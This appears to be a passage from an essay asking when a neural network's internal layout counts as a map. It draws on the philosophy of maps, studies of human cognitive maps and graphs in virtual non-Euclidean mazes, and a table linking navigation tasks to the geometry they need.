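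The Manhattan network that Beckmann and colleagues studied in 2026 used its internal layout but still made illegal turns. Legal turns on ordinary trips are therefore weak evidence of a map, and how a network responds to a blocked street is better evidence.

### Charts, diagrams, mirrors and torn maps

Even if a network uses a real match, some unusual cases raise doubts about calling it a map.

A mileage chart fails Camp's test, although anyone could draw a map from it. If the chart covers 100 cities and a surveyor corrects the position of one, someone has to change 99 entries, and the distances will be inconsistent if they miss a few. Likewise, a network that stored each distance separately would have enough information to construct a map, but it wouldn't yet have a map.

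An underground railway diagram keeps the order of the stations and the connections between lines but distorts distances and directions. In *The Cognitive Life of Maps* (2024), the philosopher Roberto Casati does not count such diagrams as maps. He requires a map to have as many dimensions as its territory and to give people a systematic way to find where a thing's location is represented. This definition admits clock faces, queues and a table of contents, which follows the order of the book, but not an alphabetical index. The cartographer Lucy Haggard, in *Review of The Cognitive Life of Maps*, objects that New York's subway map accurately preserves the connections that riders need. Haggard's position seems more useful for neural networks, as long as anyone who calls a structure a map also says which relations it preserves. GPT-2's curve of years, like the subway map, keeps the order but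 not the spacing.

A mirror-image map has every distance right, but a driver who reads it as an ordinary map will turn left instead of right. A driver who had learned to reverse each turn would have no trouble. A network learns its layout together with the later layers that use it, so a reflected layout works just as well as long as those layers fit it.

The hardest case is a set of overlapping local maps. Mathematicians describe curved surfaces this way, with an atlas, because no single flat map can cover a globe without a tear. Places that two maps share can serve as anchors for joining them, but small errors add up. If each join introduces a random error of about 2° in direction, the error after nine joins will typically be about 6°. A coordinate probe could fail badly, even though a traveller could cross the whole territory one map at a time. The local maps count as one map if the network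 can carry information from each to the next, and as a collection of separate maps if it can't.

### Mazes that no flat map can fit

Psychologists have a similar dispute about people and other animals. The idea of a cognitive map goes back to Edward Tolman, who reported in 1948 that rats could take shortcuts through mazes. Robins, Aronowitz and Stolk explain in *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* that learned responses to particular places in the maze could not account for these shortcuts. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel took the idea more literally in 1978, arguing that the hippocampus contains an inherently spatial map.

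On the metric view of maps, an animal puts everything it sees into one coordinate frame. *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals* describes how this could work. The animal tracks its own position by adding up its movements, and it converts the positions of landmarks seen at different times and from different angles into the same frame. This computation would combine separate partial maps into one.

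The rival view is that people learn a labelled graph, which consists of places, the paths between them, and rough local distances and angles. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore an unfamiliar environment freely and then asked them to go to particular targets. Their most frequent routes were ones they hadn't taken while exploring, so they had learned more than a set of routes. They also tended to choose the shortest path over longer ones with the same connections, so they had learned something about distance. Both results fit a labelled graph, but a metric map would predict them too.

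Virtual reality can separate the two views, because it allows mazes that no flat map can fit. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, compare this method to programmers trying to break their own software, and point out that nobody has prior experience of such places. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues built a virtual hedge maze with two invisible "wormholes", which moved people to another part of the maze and turned them by 90° while they kept walking normally. Only one of 50 participants reported noticing anything odd. The walls then disappeared, and the participants had to walk straight to objects they remembered. The wormholes shifted the direction of their shortcuts by about 40° on average, and some neighbouring objects swapped order. Warren and colleagues concluded that people use a labelled graph whose local measurements don't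 have to agree with one another.

In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) found that people could usually take the shortest route between remembered objects, even in impossible mazes. An earlier study had found that people pointed in badly wrong directions in such mazes. This resembles a network that encodes relations between items even though a probe can't recover their coordinates. But in the impossible mazes, participants' choices at junctions depended more on whether the same turn had led to a target before, so some of their success may have come from remembering which turns had worked.

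A modified version of the metric view remains viable. In *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023), Baumann and Mallot used Warren and colleagues' data to fit the labelled graph into a flat plane as closely as possible. The resulting map is distorted, as any flat map of that maze must be, but it predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. People with a distorted map can make the same errors as people with an inconsistent graph, so behaviour alone may not show which one a person has. Michael Peer and colleagues argued in 2021 that people can form both maps and graphs, and that the environment and the person's experience affect which they use.

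### Neighbours, detours, shortcuts and bearings

Relational geometry counts as a map in a limited sense. If a network's processing responds to relations among its activations that match relations in the world, the activations are a map of those relations, whether or not they have coordinates. The activations may still be useless for tasks that depend on other relations.

| Task | What the layout must preserve | Grade needed |
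|---|---|---|
| Find the nearest neighbour | The ranking of distances | Ordinal |
| Find a detour | Which places connect | Topological |
| Choose the shortest detour | Lengths that add up along paths | Metric along the paths |
| Take a shortcut over unfamiliar ground | Straight-line distances between places | Metric |
| Give a compass bearing | The same distances, plus north and handedness | Metric, with an anchored frame |

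Suppose a walker knows that the church is 3 km from the station and the mill is 4 km from the church. The walker can plan a 7 km route from the station to the mill via the church and compare it with other routes. But the mill could be anywhere from 1 to 7 km from the station in a straight line. If the walker also knows that the two paths meet at a right angle, the direct distance must be 5 km, and the mill must be 53° to one side of the church as seen from the station. The distances and the angle don't determine whether the mill is to the left or right of the church, or which way is north.

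A labelled graph with rough angles would support approximate shortcuts, much like those taken by people in the wormhole maze. A failed coordinate probe gives the most reason to doubt that a network can work out bearings, which need a single frame of reference for all locations. It gives less reason to doubt that the network can take shortcuts within a single context, where the frame may stay the same, and very little reason to doubt that it can find neighbours or detours.
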